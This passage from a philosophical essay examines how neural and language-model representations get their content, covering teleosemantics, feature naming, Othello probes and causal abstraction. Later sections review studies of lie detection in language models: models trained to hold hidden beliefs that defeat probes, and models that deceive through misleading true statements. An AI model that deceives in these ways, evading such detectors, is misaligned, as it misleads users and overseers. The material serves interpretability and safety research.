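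Even in the best cases, the receiver determines which signals count as different, but not what they are about. In the model, counting β and γ as one signal rules out separate contents for dusk and dark. The combined signal could still mean "not bright" or, if daytime predators hunt only in bright light, "no daytime predators about". H1 is similarly ambiguous. When a fly turns right in still surroundings, the image moves left across its eye, so the same correction is appropriate whether H1 represents the image's motion or the fly's turn.

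### Testing whether the brain uses a signal

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise the "decoder's dictum", the assumption that if an experimenter can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. Its defenders often point out that later neurons could do the same calculation as a linear decoder. Ritchie and colleagues reply that we rarely know what information the decoder uses, so we can't assume that the brain uses it too.

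Ritchie and colleagues draw their main evidence from fMRI. Researchers can decode the orientation of a grating from V1, even though a typical voxel is much wider than the columns of neurons that share a preferred orientation. There are several possible explanations. Each voxel might contain slightly more neurons that prefer one orientation, the layout of V1's map of the visual field might favour certain orientations, or the decoder might pick up responses to the edges of the stimulus. Ritchie and colleagues regard such biases as artefacts of how the data reach the decoder rather than facts about how V1 represents orientation.

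Direction of motion is an even clearer example. Most neurons in the visual area MT+ respond selectively to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. Yet fMRI decoders identify direction better from V1. This appears to be because responses in early visual areas have a directional bias that is absent from MT+. Someone who relied on decoding accuracy alone would conclude that V1 is more specialised for motion than MT+.

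Recordings from single neurons avoid some of these difficulties, but they don't show that the brain uses the information either. In the mice discussed earlier, V1 activity distinguished angles far more finely than behaviour did. Successful decoding also doesn't show that the brain uses the experimenter's way of describing the stimulus. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* recovered the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features, because a fixed rule connects the two systems even though they represent numbers differently.

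Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Cracking the neural code for sensory perception*, propose reserving the term "neural code" for the features of activity whose sensory information the animal uses to guide its behaviour. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, developed a measure of this called intersection information. It uses the stimulus s, the response r and the animal's choice c on each trial. According to *Stimulus information guides the emergence of behavior-related signals in primary somatosensory cortex*, which applies it to learning, one calculates

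$$II(s;r;c) = \min\{\,SI(c;\{s,r\}),\; SI(s;\{c,r\})\,\}$$

The first term is the information about the choice that the stimulus and the response share, and the second is the information about the stimulus that the choice and the response share. If the response is independent of the stimulus, the intersection information is zero, however well the response predicts the choice.

Intersection information improves on decoding the stimulus alone, but it still relies on correlations. Suppose there are two equally likely stimuli. Neuron A matches the stimulus on every trial, but the animal doesn't use it. Neuron B matches the stimulus on only 80% of trials, and the animal always chooses according to B. Neuron A carries 1 bit about the stimulus and B carries 0.28 bits. By the definition above, the intersection information is 0.28 bits for both. A's value is above zero even though A doesn't affect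 the choice, because A and the choice are both correlated with the stimulus.

The animal's mistakes distinguish the two neurons, because on those trials B's activity matches the wrong choice while A's matches the stimulus. But the activity of a third neuron that merely copied B would also match the wrong choices. Panzeri and colleagues therefore recommend combining intersection information with experiments that change the neural activity directly.

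In 1990, Salzman, Britten and Newsome did an experiment of this kind with monkeys trained to report which way a field of dots was moving. When the researchers electrically stimulated groups of neurons in area MT that preferred a particular direction, the monkeys reported that direction more often, although the dots had not changed. The researchers changed the neurons' activity themselves, so a correlation with activity in some other area can't explain the result.

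Stimulation shows that activity affects a report, which is evidence for what Pohl and colleagues call functionality, but it doesn't fully determine what the activity represents. While a monkey keeps its eyes still, dots that move left on the screen always produce the same motion on the retina. The stimulated neurons could represent either motion and have the same effect on the monkey's report. Varying the monkey's eye movements would help to show which motion the neurons follow, but even if they followed the motion on the retina, they might still represent the motion of the dots, though imperfectly.

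Intersection information has the same limitation. It uses the stimulus variable the experimenter named, and its value doesn't change if we replace that variable with another that varies with it on every trial.

### What natural selection favoured

Perhaps what a mechanism's signals represent depends on why the mechanism exists. Theories that base content on biological function are called teleosemantics. Philosophers often test them on the frog, which snaps at flies and also at small dark pellets. In a simplified version of the example, each cell in an array in the frog's eye makes the tongue shoot out towards a particular location. On these theories, the function of the cells determines whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

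Frogs have these cells partly because catching flies helped their ancestors survive. But we can also say that the cells helped by detecting small dark things, since most of those were flies. In *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, Martínez shows why counting the benefits doesn't favour either description. He imagines a creature called Democritus, with a mechanism that switches on whenever a round, orange thing, usually a peach, is nearby, and makes Democritus eat it.

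Suppose the mechanism switches on 100 times, for 80 peaches and 20 other things. Each peach adds 10 units of fitness and each of the other things subtracts 5. If the mechanism's function is to indicate peaches, its 80 successes add 800 units and its 20 false alarms subtract 100, for a total of 700. If its function is to indicate orange, round things, it has 100 successes that add an average of 7 units each, which also totals 700. The two descriptions differ only in whether the 20 other things count as false alarms or successes. Martínez proves that the two totals are equal whatever the sizes of the gains and losses.

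Philosophers have tried to solve this problem by looking at either what causes a signal or how it is used. Ruth Millikan starts from the part of the system that uses the signal. As Shea (2018) describes her theory in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a signal's content is the condition that explains how the resulting behaviour led to survival and reproduction. Snapping helped frogs when it caught food, so the cell represents food, and a snap at a pellet is a mistake.

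Martínez objects to theories of this kind because many conditions have to hold for the behaviour to help. Democritus benefits only if the peach is nutritious, has no poison on it and isn't near a predator. If we include every such condition in the content, the signal means something like "a thing that is good for Democritus", which is too general to be a plausible content.

Karen Neander starts from what the animal can detect. The frog can't tell a fly from a pellet, so on her theory the cell represents something small, dark and moving. When the frog snaps at a pellet, its detection mechanism is working normally, so there is no error. Her theory doesn't need a long list of conditions for success, but it may pick out causes that are too near the brain, such as a shadow on the retina. According to Shea, Neander needs a separate principle to exclude these.

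Shea also argues that we need to be able to say that an animal represents something it can't reliably distinguish from everything else. If we moved a toad to a place full of small dark things that weren't prey, it would snap often and eat little. "It mistook them for prey" would explain this failure, whereas "it correctly detected small dark things" wouldn't.

### Shea's criterion

Shea's own theory concerns the causal explanation of successful behaviour and starts from what he calls task functions. An outcome is a task function if the system can produce it in a range of circumstances and if it has persisted partly because of natural selection, learning or its contribution to the organism's survival. Catching a fly at a certain location is a task function of the frog's mechanism.

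A component then represents a condition C if its correlation with C plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs its task functions. The role is mediated if the explanation also needs a correlation between C and something else. For example, the cell's correlation with small dark things explains how frogs catch flies only if we add that small dark things are often flies. Its correlation with flies explains this without the extra step. Like "small dark thing", the pattern of light on the retina fails this test because it helps explain the catch only through its correlation with flies.

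Shea's theory answers the distality problem differently from any measure of information. The retinal image shares at least as much information with the cell as the fly does, but on Shea's theory the cell doesn't necessarily represent the variable it correlates with best. What it represents depends on how directly each correlation explains success at a distant object.

To find such correlations, Shea suggests a test: look for the one whose strengthening would most improve the system's performance and whose weakening would most harm it. Suppose a frog's cell fires for 90 flies and 10 pellets. All 100 are small and dark, so the cell's firing is already a perfect sign of a small dark thing. If it fired for 100 flies instead, it would be no better a sign of one, but the frog could catch ten more flies. The test therefore favours "fly". Shea treats the test only as evidence because, for example,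 a backup mechanism could keep performance steady even when an important correlation weakened.

The test also needs a restriction on which conditions count. If we allowed a condition such as "there is a fly here and nothing in the frog is about to go wrong", strengthening the cell's correlation with it would improve performance even more. Shea excludes artificial conditions like this, and most disjunctions, because they are poor candidates for causal explanations. Eliasmith excluded disjunctions for a similar reason, but Shea can better explain why some responses are errors, because he requires content to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails.

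The cell that fires for every dog and for foxes at dusk might make the animal hide. If hiding has helped only because dogs are dangerous, then the danger from dogs explains why the response persists, so the cell represents dogs and its response to a fox is a mistake. If foxes are just as dangerous, the response to them is useful, and there is less reason to call it an error. The cell could have exactly the same mutual information with every variable in the experiment in both cases.

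The same reasoning applies to the predator whose avoidance state matched droneflies better than bees. Avoidance helps the predator because bees sting, so on Shea's theory the state can represent bees however many droneflies there are. The case of the two surfaces that look the same colour is different. If it makes no difference to the animal which surface is present, there is no reason to count its response to one of them as a mistake.

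Some consequences of Shea's theory are less appealing. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimus, which are attracted to the red light of the setting sun and climb hills to reach it, so they avoid snorfs, predators that hunt in the valleys. Pietroski meant the example to suggest that the kimus represent redness, since they cannot detect snorfs. Shea's theory implies that, if the kimus are simple enough, they represent the snorf-free direction. Shea accepts this and argues that our intuitions about the contents of such simple states deserve little weight.

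Martínez proposes to resolve the problem of indeterminacy by combining the candidates, so that the content is a cluster of properties that occur together for a common reason, as the colour, shape and nutritional value of peaches do. Shea objects with the example of a rainforest frog that lays its eggs in small pools of water, almost all of which are in pitcher plants. The plant explains why the sights and smells that guide the frog occur together, but the eggs need only the water, so it would not be a mistake for the frog to use a pool outside a plant.

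### How much determinacy to expect

Even on Shea's theory, the content of the frog's cell isn't fully determinate. He excludes "something worth eating" because the frog catches other kinds of prey with other mechanisms, and giving them all the same content would hide what each one does. But "fly" and "flying nutritious object" seem to explain success equally well, so he concludes that the content is indeterminate between them. "Fly" is also unclear, since it might mean only certain insects or might include other flying invertebrates.

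Shea doesn't consider this a defect. The frog's mechanism is simple and doesn't depend on the difference between a fly and a flying nutritious object. We could say that the cell has both contents, or a single content that our words are too precise to express. He expects contents to be more determinate in systems with more parts, because the contents of the parts have to fit together.

One of his examples is a system in the prefrontal cortex that judges either the colour or the motion of dots on a screen, depending on the context. A component that responds to colour could represent that most of the dots are red, or that the display as a whole is mostly red. Another component, which tracks the context, could represent that the reward depends on the colour of most dots, or on the overall colour. Only two of the four combinations explain how the system gets the reward, because the colour property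 that the first component represents has to be the one the reward depends on. The choice between those two combinations applies to the system as a whole rather than to either component.

A wider range of uses can also narrow down what a signal represents. Shea argues that the system people and animals use to compare quantities represents number rather than total surface area, because number explains its success with many different collections of objects. In experiments, researchers can ensure that success depends on number by rewarding the choice of the more numerous collection. But a fish might have a similar mechanism that evolved only to help it follow the larger shoal. Its signals could then represent the number of other fish of its species rather than number in general.

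A one-to-one relabelling causes less trouble for Shea's theory than for Fisher information. Shea treats descriptions of the same condition in the world as expressing the same content, and a sound pressure of 20 millipascals is the same condition as a level of 60 decibels. Nothing about the animal therefore has to determine which unit its neurons use. This reasoning doesn't apply to the choice between a fly and a flying nutritious object, because these are different properties, even if the same objects have both.

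### Whether the theorist's purposes matter

The philosopher Frances Egan has a different explanation of why several contents can fit the same mechanism. On her view, a computational theory specifies the mathematical function a mechanism computes. Descriptions in terms of flies, edges or faces are a gloss that helps theorists connect the computation with what they want to explain. The appropriate content therefore depends partly on the theorist's purposes. For the frog, "small dark moving thing" may suit an explanation of how the eye detects a target, and "food" may suit an explanation of how the frog stays alive.

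This would explain why Millikan and Neander can agree about everything the frog does and still assign different contents to its cell. But it also means that whether the frog was wrong about the pellet depends on what a theorist is trying to explain. That is unwelcome to anyone who hoped the frog could misrepresent the pellet whether or not anyone studied it.

According to Shea, content does not depend on our interests. He accepts that our interests may affect whether we explain behaviour by appealing to representations at all, but argues that they don't affect whether a correlation helps to cause an outcome to persist. If causal explanation did turn out to depend on our interests, content would too, but so would the explanations that every other science gives.

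I think this answers only part of Egan's challenge. Even if causal explanations are objective, someone has to choose what to explain. Shea himself says that Neander's theory suits a different question, which is how a toad tracks its prey rather than why its behaviour succeeds. His example of the toad surrounded by small dark things is a good reason to prefer his question when we want to explain failure, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong with hers.

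Even if we ask only about success, we face a similar choice, because we can describe the frog's task in more than one way. If the task is catching flies, the cell's correlation with flies is enough to explain success. If the task is getting food, we also need the fact that flies are nutritious, so "flying nutritious object" seems the more direct answer. In the frog's history, catching a fly and getting food were usually the same event. More recordings or stimulation experiments could show in greater detail how the cell helps the frog eat, but both descriptions of the task would still fit the results.

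## Do the features found in trained networks have the same ambiguity?

Unlike neuroscientists, researchers who study an artificial neural network can record all of its units exactly and repeat any input as often as they like. But they still have to name a variable before they can say what a given part of the network encodes, and many properties of ordinary text are correlated.

Most of this research concerns language models, which are networks trained to predict the next word. The text passes through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word. These activations are the population response r. A feature is a unit or direction in the activations that researchers take to stand for some property. A direction is a weighted sum of activations, like the one in a linear decoder. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability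 Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers also use "feature" for the property itself, which blurs the distinction between what is represented and the physical state that represents it.

One way to find features is to train a probe, a small model that predicts a named property from a network's activations. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a translation network. A researcher labels each input text as English or French and trains a probe to predict the label from the activations of the network's first layer. If the probe becomes accurate, those activations carry information about the language of the text. The researcher names the variable by choosing the labels.

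A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds features without labels. It approximates each list of activations x as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_M d_M$$

Training adjusts the autoencoder so that this sum comes close to x while nearly all of the coefficients f are zero for any given word. This produces a list of unnamed directions. A person or another language model then reads the texts for which a coefficient is largest and describes what they have in common. In this case, the variable comes from whoever writes the description.

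### Names taken from the strongest examples

A description of a feature based on the texts that activate it most can depend heavily on which texts the researchers used. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this with the language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They gave the model 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions posted on Quora, two selections from Wikipedia, and novels. For each neuron they examined, they looked at the ten sentences from one source that activated it most.

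Among the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia selections, they were about historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these collections could have given the neuron a clear name, but each collection would have suggested a completely different one.

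Neuron 221 was not unusual, since neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. To find these patterns, two people read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held a neuron's strongest examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, but in only 14% of the random sets.

They also found patterns in 82% of the sets for directions that Bolukbasi and colleagues had chosen at random. A clear pattern is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a special role. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction will often resemble each other. The activations for each source also occupy their own region of activation space, so the sentences furthest along a direction differ from one source to the next.

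Some directions do have a more stable relation to the text. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activity rose. Within a single source, this happened for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs. Only 5.9% of pairs changed in the same direction in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages used for question answering. That is about twice the 3% expected if the two sources had nothing in common, but most of the patterns appeared in only one source.

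A physiologist who names a cell after its most effective stimulus runs the same risk, since a different set of stimuli might have included a more effective one. Researchers can reduce the risk for a network's features by testing whether a person or a second language model can predict, from the description alone, which new texts will activate the feature.

Suppose that a feature is active in 100 of 10,000 new sentences, and that the ten strongest examples are all about the Golden Gate Bridge. Of the 50 sentences about the bridge, 40 activate the feature. The description "the Golden Gate Bridge" is then correct for 80% of the sentences it covers, but it covers only 40% of the sentences that activate the feature. These two figures are the forward and backward probabilities from Usher's theory. A researcher could not learn the second figure from the ten strongest examples, or detect a problem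 like the one with neuron 221 by testing new sentences from the same source.

Scoring descriptions in this way brings back the disjunction problem. If the other 60 sentences are about lighthouses, "the Golden Gate Bridge or a lighthouse" will score better than "the Golden Gate Bridge". As with the cell that fired for dogs and foxes at dusk, the best-scoring description is the one under which no response can count as an error. Researchers can require short descriptions, but then the choice depends partly on which things happen to have short names.

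### Names taken from the effect on the output

One can also describe a feature by what it makes the network write. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) does this for neurons that help predict one particular word. It argues that these neurons are less likely to produce the illusion found in BERT, because each should promote its word in any context. The test sentences for each neuron also came from at least two parts of a varied text collection. But the paper accepts that the illusion could still occur if a neuron was most active in only one kind of text.

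Describing a feature by its inputs can give a different label from describing it by its output. Suppose a feature is active inside brackets and makes a closing bracket more likely. We might call it "text in brackets" based on its inputs, or "a bracket is about to close" based on its output. Neander and Millikan disagreed about the frog in much the same way.

For some features, the two descriptions agree. Yetman discusses a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its original value, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated answers and identified itself as the bridge. This agreement makes it unlikely that the feature's name depends only on which texts the researchers happened to read. It doesn't show whether the feature represents the bridge itself or things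 that almost always appear with it in writing, such as its colour and the bay it crosses.

The level of detail in a sparse autoencoder's features also depends on the researchers' settings. The same activations can yield more or fewer features, a problem known as feature splitting. One dictionary might contain a single feature for dogs, while a larger one contains separate features for breeds. If the dog feature is also active for a few texts about wolves, we might call that a mistake, but the larger dictionary might assign the same activity to a wolf feature.

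Williams and colleagues question whether there is one correct dictionary. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one, and researchers might likewise choose a dictionary to suit their purpose, such as controlling a model's output or detecting deception. This is close to Egan's view of content in neuroscience and has the same drawback. Whether the activity for wolves was a mistake would depend partly on what the researchers wanted to do.

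### Black or white, mine or yours

Networks trained to play the board game Othello show how the choice of labels can change the conclusion even when two sets of labels describe the same board. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on a 64-tile board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

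*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a network on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, the move it ranked highest was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of tiles in every layer, while the best nonlinear probe misclassified only 1.7%. They concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

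Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They labelled discs "mine" if they belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if they belonged to the opponent, instead of "black" and "white". With the new labels, a linear probe identified up to 99.6% of tiles correctly, while their linear probes reached 75% with the old ones.

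To see how one set of labels converts into the other, let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Let p be 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. If m is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", then

$$m = c\,p \qquad \text{and} \qquad c = m\,p$$

On black's turns, "mine" means black, and on white's turns it means white. Suppose the network has a direction whose activity follows m, which marks whether a piece is "mine". Black is to move in half of a game's positions, so this direction's average correlation with colour is about zero. A linear probe can't recover colour from m, because that requires multiplying m by p, the player to move, and a linear probe can only add. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication if the activations also encode whose turn it is.

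This also explains the linear probes' scores for colour. According to Li and colleagues' figures, about 53% of tiles are empty. A probe that recognised every empty tile and guessed the colour of every disc would be right on that 53% and on half of the remaining 47%, or about 76.5% of all tiles. That is close to the scores of 75% in one study and just under 80% in the other.

Once we know whose turn it is, each label in one set corresponds to exactly one label in the other. Mutual information therefore gives no reason to prefer either set, and the case for "mine or yours" has to rest on other evidence.

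The network's task is one reason to prefer "mine" and "yours". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the network has to predict moves for both players, and that whose turn it is depends on the length of the list of moves. With these labels, the same rule determines the legal moves on every turn, while with "black" and "white" the rule has to switch each time. Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the network that draw information only from the current player's earlier moves, and others that draw it only from the opponent's.

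The linear probe's success is weaker evidence, because it supports "mine or yours" only if we assume that networks represent things as directions. Nanda and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an imagined network that calculates gravity, which depends on the square of the distance between two objects, and a neuron whose activity equals that square. We could say that the neuron represents distance nonlinearly or that it represents squared distance linearly. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". The same question arose for neurons in the ear when we compared pascals with decibels.

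*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained several language models on Othello and reports that their representations could be matched to positions on the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples or probes of this kind. This is further evidence that such networks learn the layout of the board, but it doesn't help to choose between "black" and "mine" because it concerns where the tiles are.

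### Truth, or what people commonly say

Many researchers hope to find a feature that represents truth, because they could then check whether a language model's answers match the information inside the model. But true statements differ from false ones in many other ways. For example, people assert true statements more often.

Suppose a direction in a network tracks only whether a statement is commonly asserted, and a researcher tests it as a truth probe on 1,000 statements. Of these, 450 are true and commonly asserted, 50 are true but not commonly asserted, 50 are false but commonly asserted, and 450 are false and not commonly asserted. The direction classifies 900 of the statements correctly and has 1 − H(0.1) = 0.531 bits of mutual information with truth. If the researcher instead uses 250 statements of each kind, it classifies half of them correctly and has zero mutual information with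 truth.

Directions that track a mixture of the two properties are harder to detect.

| What the direction tracks | Score as a truth probe on the original statements | Score with 250 of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Commonly asserted | 90% | 50% |
| True and commonly asserted | 95% | 75% |
| True or commonly asserted | 95% | 75% |
| True | 100% | 100% |

Errors in the labels can reverse the ranking. Suppose the people labeling the original statements are often misled by how familiar a statement sounds, and mislabel 30 of the 50 uncommon truths and 30 of the 50 common falsehoods. The direction that tracks commonness then matches 96% of the labels, while a direction that tracks truth perfectly matches only 94%.

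Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found a problem of this kind in real truth probes. They repeated an experiment by Azaria and Mitchell, who trained probes on true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell tested each probe on a topic left out of its training, to check that it had not just learned about particular topics. The probes again did well when Levinstein and Herrmann used LLaMA 30b, a model with 33 billion parameters. Almost none of the statements contained a negation, so Levinstein and Herrmann added statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover the three layers they tested.

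| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated, after training on plain statements about other topics | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated, after training on plain statements about all topics and negated ones about the other topic | 53–60% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other property that correlates with truth in the training statements.

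The scores below 50% suggest what that property was. Let k be 1 if the claim without the "not" is true and −1 if it is false, and let q be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The statement's truth value is then t = kq, the same kind of formula that related the two labellings in Othello. The variables t and k are coextensive on plain statements and opposite on negated ones. A probe that is about 82% accurate on plain statements would therefore score about 82% on negated statements if it tracked t, and about 18% if it tracked k. The scores for scientific facts were between these, so the probes may have tracked a mixture of t and k. For example, they could have responded partly to whether the words "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together.

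Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method that doesn't need labels, developed by Burns and colleagues. It uses pairs consisting of a plain statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻. The probe gives each one a number p between 0 and 1, and training minimises

$$\bigl(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\bigr)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is small if the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Burns and colleagues often reported accuracy above 80%. In Levinstein and Herrmann's version, the probes satisfied the formula almost perfectly but were only 50–57% accurate. In two of the three layers, the probes' average output was at least 0.97 for plain statements and at most 0.04 for negated ones. They had learned to detect the word "not", even though the researchers had adjusted the activations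 to hide it.

A better adjustment might fix that error, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that consistency can't single out truth. For any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P, and the probability that it is false or lacks P, also add up to 1. A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore be just as consistent as a probe for "true". Without labels, the experimenter no longer chooses the variable used in training, but variables other than truth still satisfy the consistency condition.

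### Tests on wider sets of statements

Researchers have since trained truth probes that work on negated statements. Williams and colleagues report that Marks and Tegmark assembled new datasets in response to the criticism. *Truth is Universal* describes a classifier that distinguishes simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detects more complex lies with 95% accuracy.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that the earlier failure was due more to the language model than to the probe. It trains probes on plain statements about six topics and tests them on negated statements about the same topics, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A probe passes if it scores a true statement higher than a false one more than half the time. This test would rule out a probe that tracked only k, but a probe that tracked a mixture could still pass.

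Negation is also the easiest rival to remove. In a follow-up paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein point out that anyone can add a "not" to a sentence, whereas other properties that coincide with truth are harder to separate from it. Their original list of rivals includes "true and verifiable". To separate this from "true", a researcher would need true statements that nobody can verify, but would have no way to label them correctly. A larger dataset would not solve this problem, because it comes from the labels.

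More recent tests often concern lies rather than false statements, which adds more correlated variables. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on a dataset that counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise answers correctly. Every lie therefore comes after an instruction to deceive, and unless many of the honest replies do too, a probe could score well by detecting the instruction. To check whether its probes detect lying in general, the study also tests them on three other kinds of lie, but only one of its four language models has data for all three.

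*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors, including two kinds of probe. Across 31 models of widely varying sizes, the detectors worked better on more capable models when the prompt gave the model a reason to lie. Cooney also trained 13 models to have hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and checked those beliefs in the reasoning the models wrote before answering. Both probes did much worse on these models. Only a detector that read the written reasoning still did well, with 82% accuracy averaged over lies and honest replies. Cooney notes that this was partly because the checking process favoured beliefs that show up in such reasoning.

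The probes may have partly detected the effects of prompts that encourage lying, which the trained models did not need to lie. Or the additional training may have changed how the models represented truth. The fall in accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, a probe's success at detecting prompted lies is poor evidence that it will detect other lies. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

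Even a perfect truth probe might not detect deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) criticises the assumption that deception and lying cover the same cases. In experiments with three open-source language models, some reliably deceived by making misleading statements that were not false. If a model has damaged a file and says only that the file was fine this morning, a truth probe would not flag the statement, because it is true. Fiction and jokes, meanwhile, contain false statements that are not lies. So researchers have to decide whether they want a probe for falsehood, lying or deception before they can choose the statements to test it on.

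### Are probes just relying on heuristics?

Yetman accepts that negated statements pose a real problem, but argues that it is "no different in principle" from the problem of heuristics, the shortcuts that networks often learn. His example is a study of whether BERT could detect when one sentence implies another. BERT did well on common tests partly by using the rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. By this rule, "the dog chased the cat" implies "the cat chased the dog". BERT failed on tests designed so that the rule gave wrong answers.

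Yetman argues that whether such a rule counts as a reliable ability depends on the circumstances and on what we want to explain. The rule may well explain BERT's success on the common tests, but it would be a poor basis for claiming that BERT understands language. On his view, the same applies to a truth probe that has learned a property correlated with truth.

Yetman gives two reasons why probes are still useful. If every probe a researcher tries fails, that is strong evidence, though not proof, that the activations carry no information about truth or anything correlated with it. If a probe succeeds, the activations do carry information about truth, even if only through a correlated property. He compares this to V1, whose activity directly indicates patterns of light on the retina but also carries information about objects.

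The strength of the evidence from failed probes depends on which probes the researcher tried. Someone who had tried only linear probes for colour in the Othello network would have found little sign of the colour information, even though almost all of it was in the network. For this reason, Yetman recommends trying many kinds of probe.

His point about successful probes is correct, but it establishes less than a researcher looking for truth would want. The direction that tracked commonness carried 0.531 bits about truth, but it carried none when the researcher tested the same network with equal numbers of each kind of statement. The comparison with V1 is also too favourable. Objects affect V1 through the light they reflect, and this link holds almost wherever an animal looks. The link between truth and common assertion depends on what people write, and it fails for popular misconceptions and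 little-known facts, where a truth probe would be most useful.

BERT relied on a heuristic, and its wrong answers showed how it was doing the task. But a probe is a separate model from the network, so its errors show which property the probe learned. The network may also contain a better direction that the probe missed.

The other difference, which matters more for the question of content, is that there is an agreed standard for judging BERT's answer but not for judging the activity of a direction inside a network. Everyone agrees that "the dog chased the cat" does not imply "the cat chased the dog", so BERT's answer is wrong whatever rule produced it. But suppose a direction is strongly active for the popular falsehood that people use only 10% of their brains. This activity is a mistake if the direction represents truth, but accurate if it represents what people commonly say. As with the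 cell that fired for foxes at dusk, even a complete record of the direction's responses wouldn't show which of them were errors.

Yetman leaves open what determines the content of a language model's representations. He requires that a representation carry information and that the network use this information in its behaviour, which researchers can test by changing the activations and observing what the network does. He doesn't require that a representation be able to misrepresent anything.

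## Does complete access to a network settle what its features represent?

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, imagine that researchers could record and change any activity in a brain as precisely as they liked, and ask what those researchers would still have to do to explain thought. Researchers who study artificial networks are already close to this position. They can try any input and set any activation to an exact value, limited mainly by computing time. If they trained the network themselves, they also know its training data and its objective, the quantity that training adjusts the network to improve. Each of these kinds of access removes some of the ambiguity about what a feature represents.

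### Trying any input

Networks usually lack the noise and drift that complicate recordings from brains. Researchers can also write any number of inputs to separate correlated variables, as they did with negated statements for truth probes.

Researchers with complete access to a language model still can't try every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten words. They could record every response of a very small network, but even that record wouldn't solve the disjunction problem.

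### Swapping activations between inputs

Changing activations tests whether a network uses the information that a probe finds. Suppose that a network sees two pairs of pictures and has to answer "yes" if the pictures are identical in both pairs or different in both pairs, and "no" otherwise. If the first pair is a circle and a square and the second is a smiling face and a frowning one, the right answer is "yes". If the first pair is two circles instead, the right answer is "no". One hypothesis is that the network works out whether the pictures in the first pair are identical (B₁) and whether those in the second pair are identical (B₂), then answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree.

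To test whether certain activations play the role of B₁, a researcher can swap them between two inputs:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as two circles and two smiling faces. It answers "yes".
2. Run it on a source input in which the first pair differs, such as a circle and a square with two smiling faces. Record the activations that might carry B₁.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite those activations with the recorded ones.
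4. Work out what the hypothesis predicts. B₁ is now "different" and B₂ is still "same", so the answer should change to "no".
5. Check whether the network gives that answer, and repeat with many other pairs of inputs.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used such swaps to study networks that classify whether one sentence implies another. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the hypothesised algorithm give the same output. If they agree on every swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that correctly predicts what the network does both normally and when someone interferes with it.

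Trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore rotates the activations onto new axes, replaces the values on some of them, and rotates back. Training finds the rotation that gives the highest accuracy. Geiger and colleagues report that the two-step algorithm for comparing pairs matched a trained network's activations after a rotation, but did not match any sets of individual neurons.

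Swaps can separate some descriptions that mutual information can't. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that solves the same task with different intermediate steps. It computes D₁, whether the first pair is the same, and D₂, the final answer, directly from all four pictures. Its output copies D₂. If we write 1 for "same" or "yes" and −1 for "different" or "no", then

$$B_1 = D_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad B_2 = D_1 D_2$$

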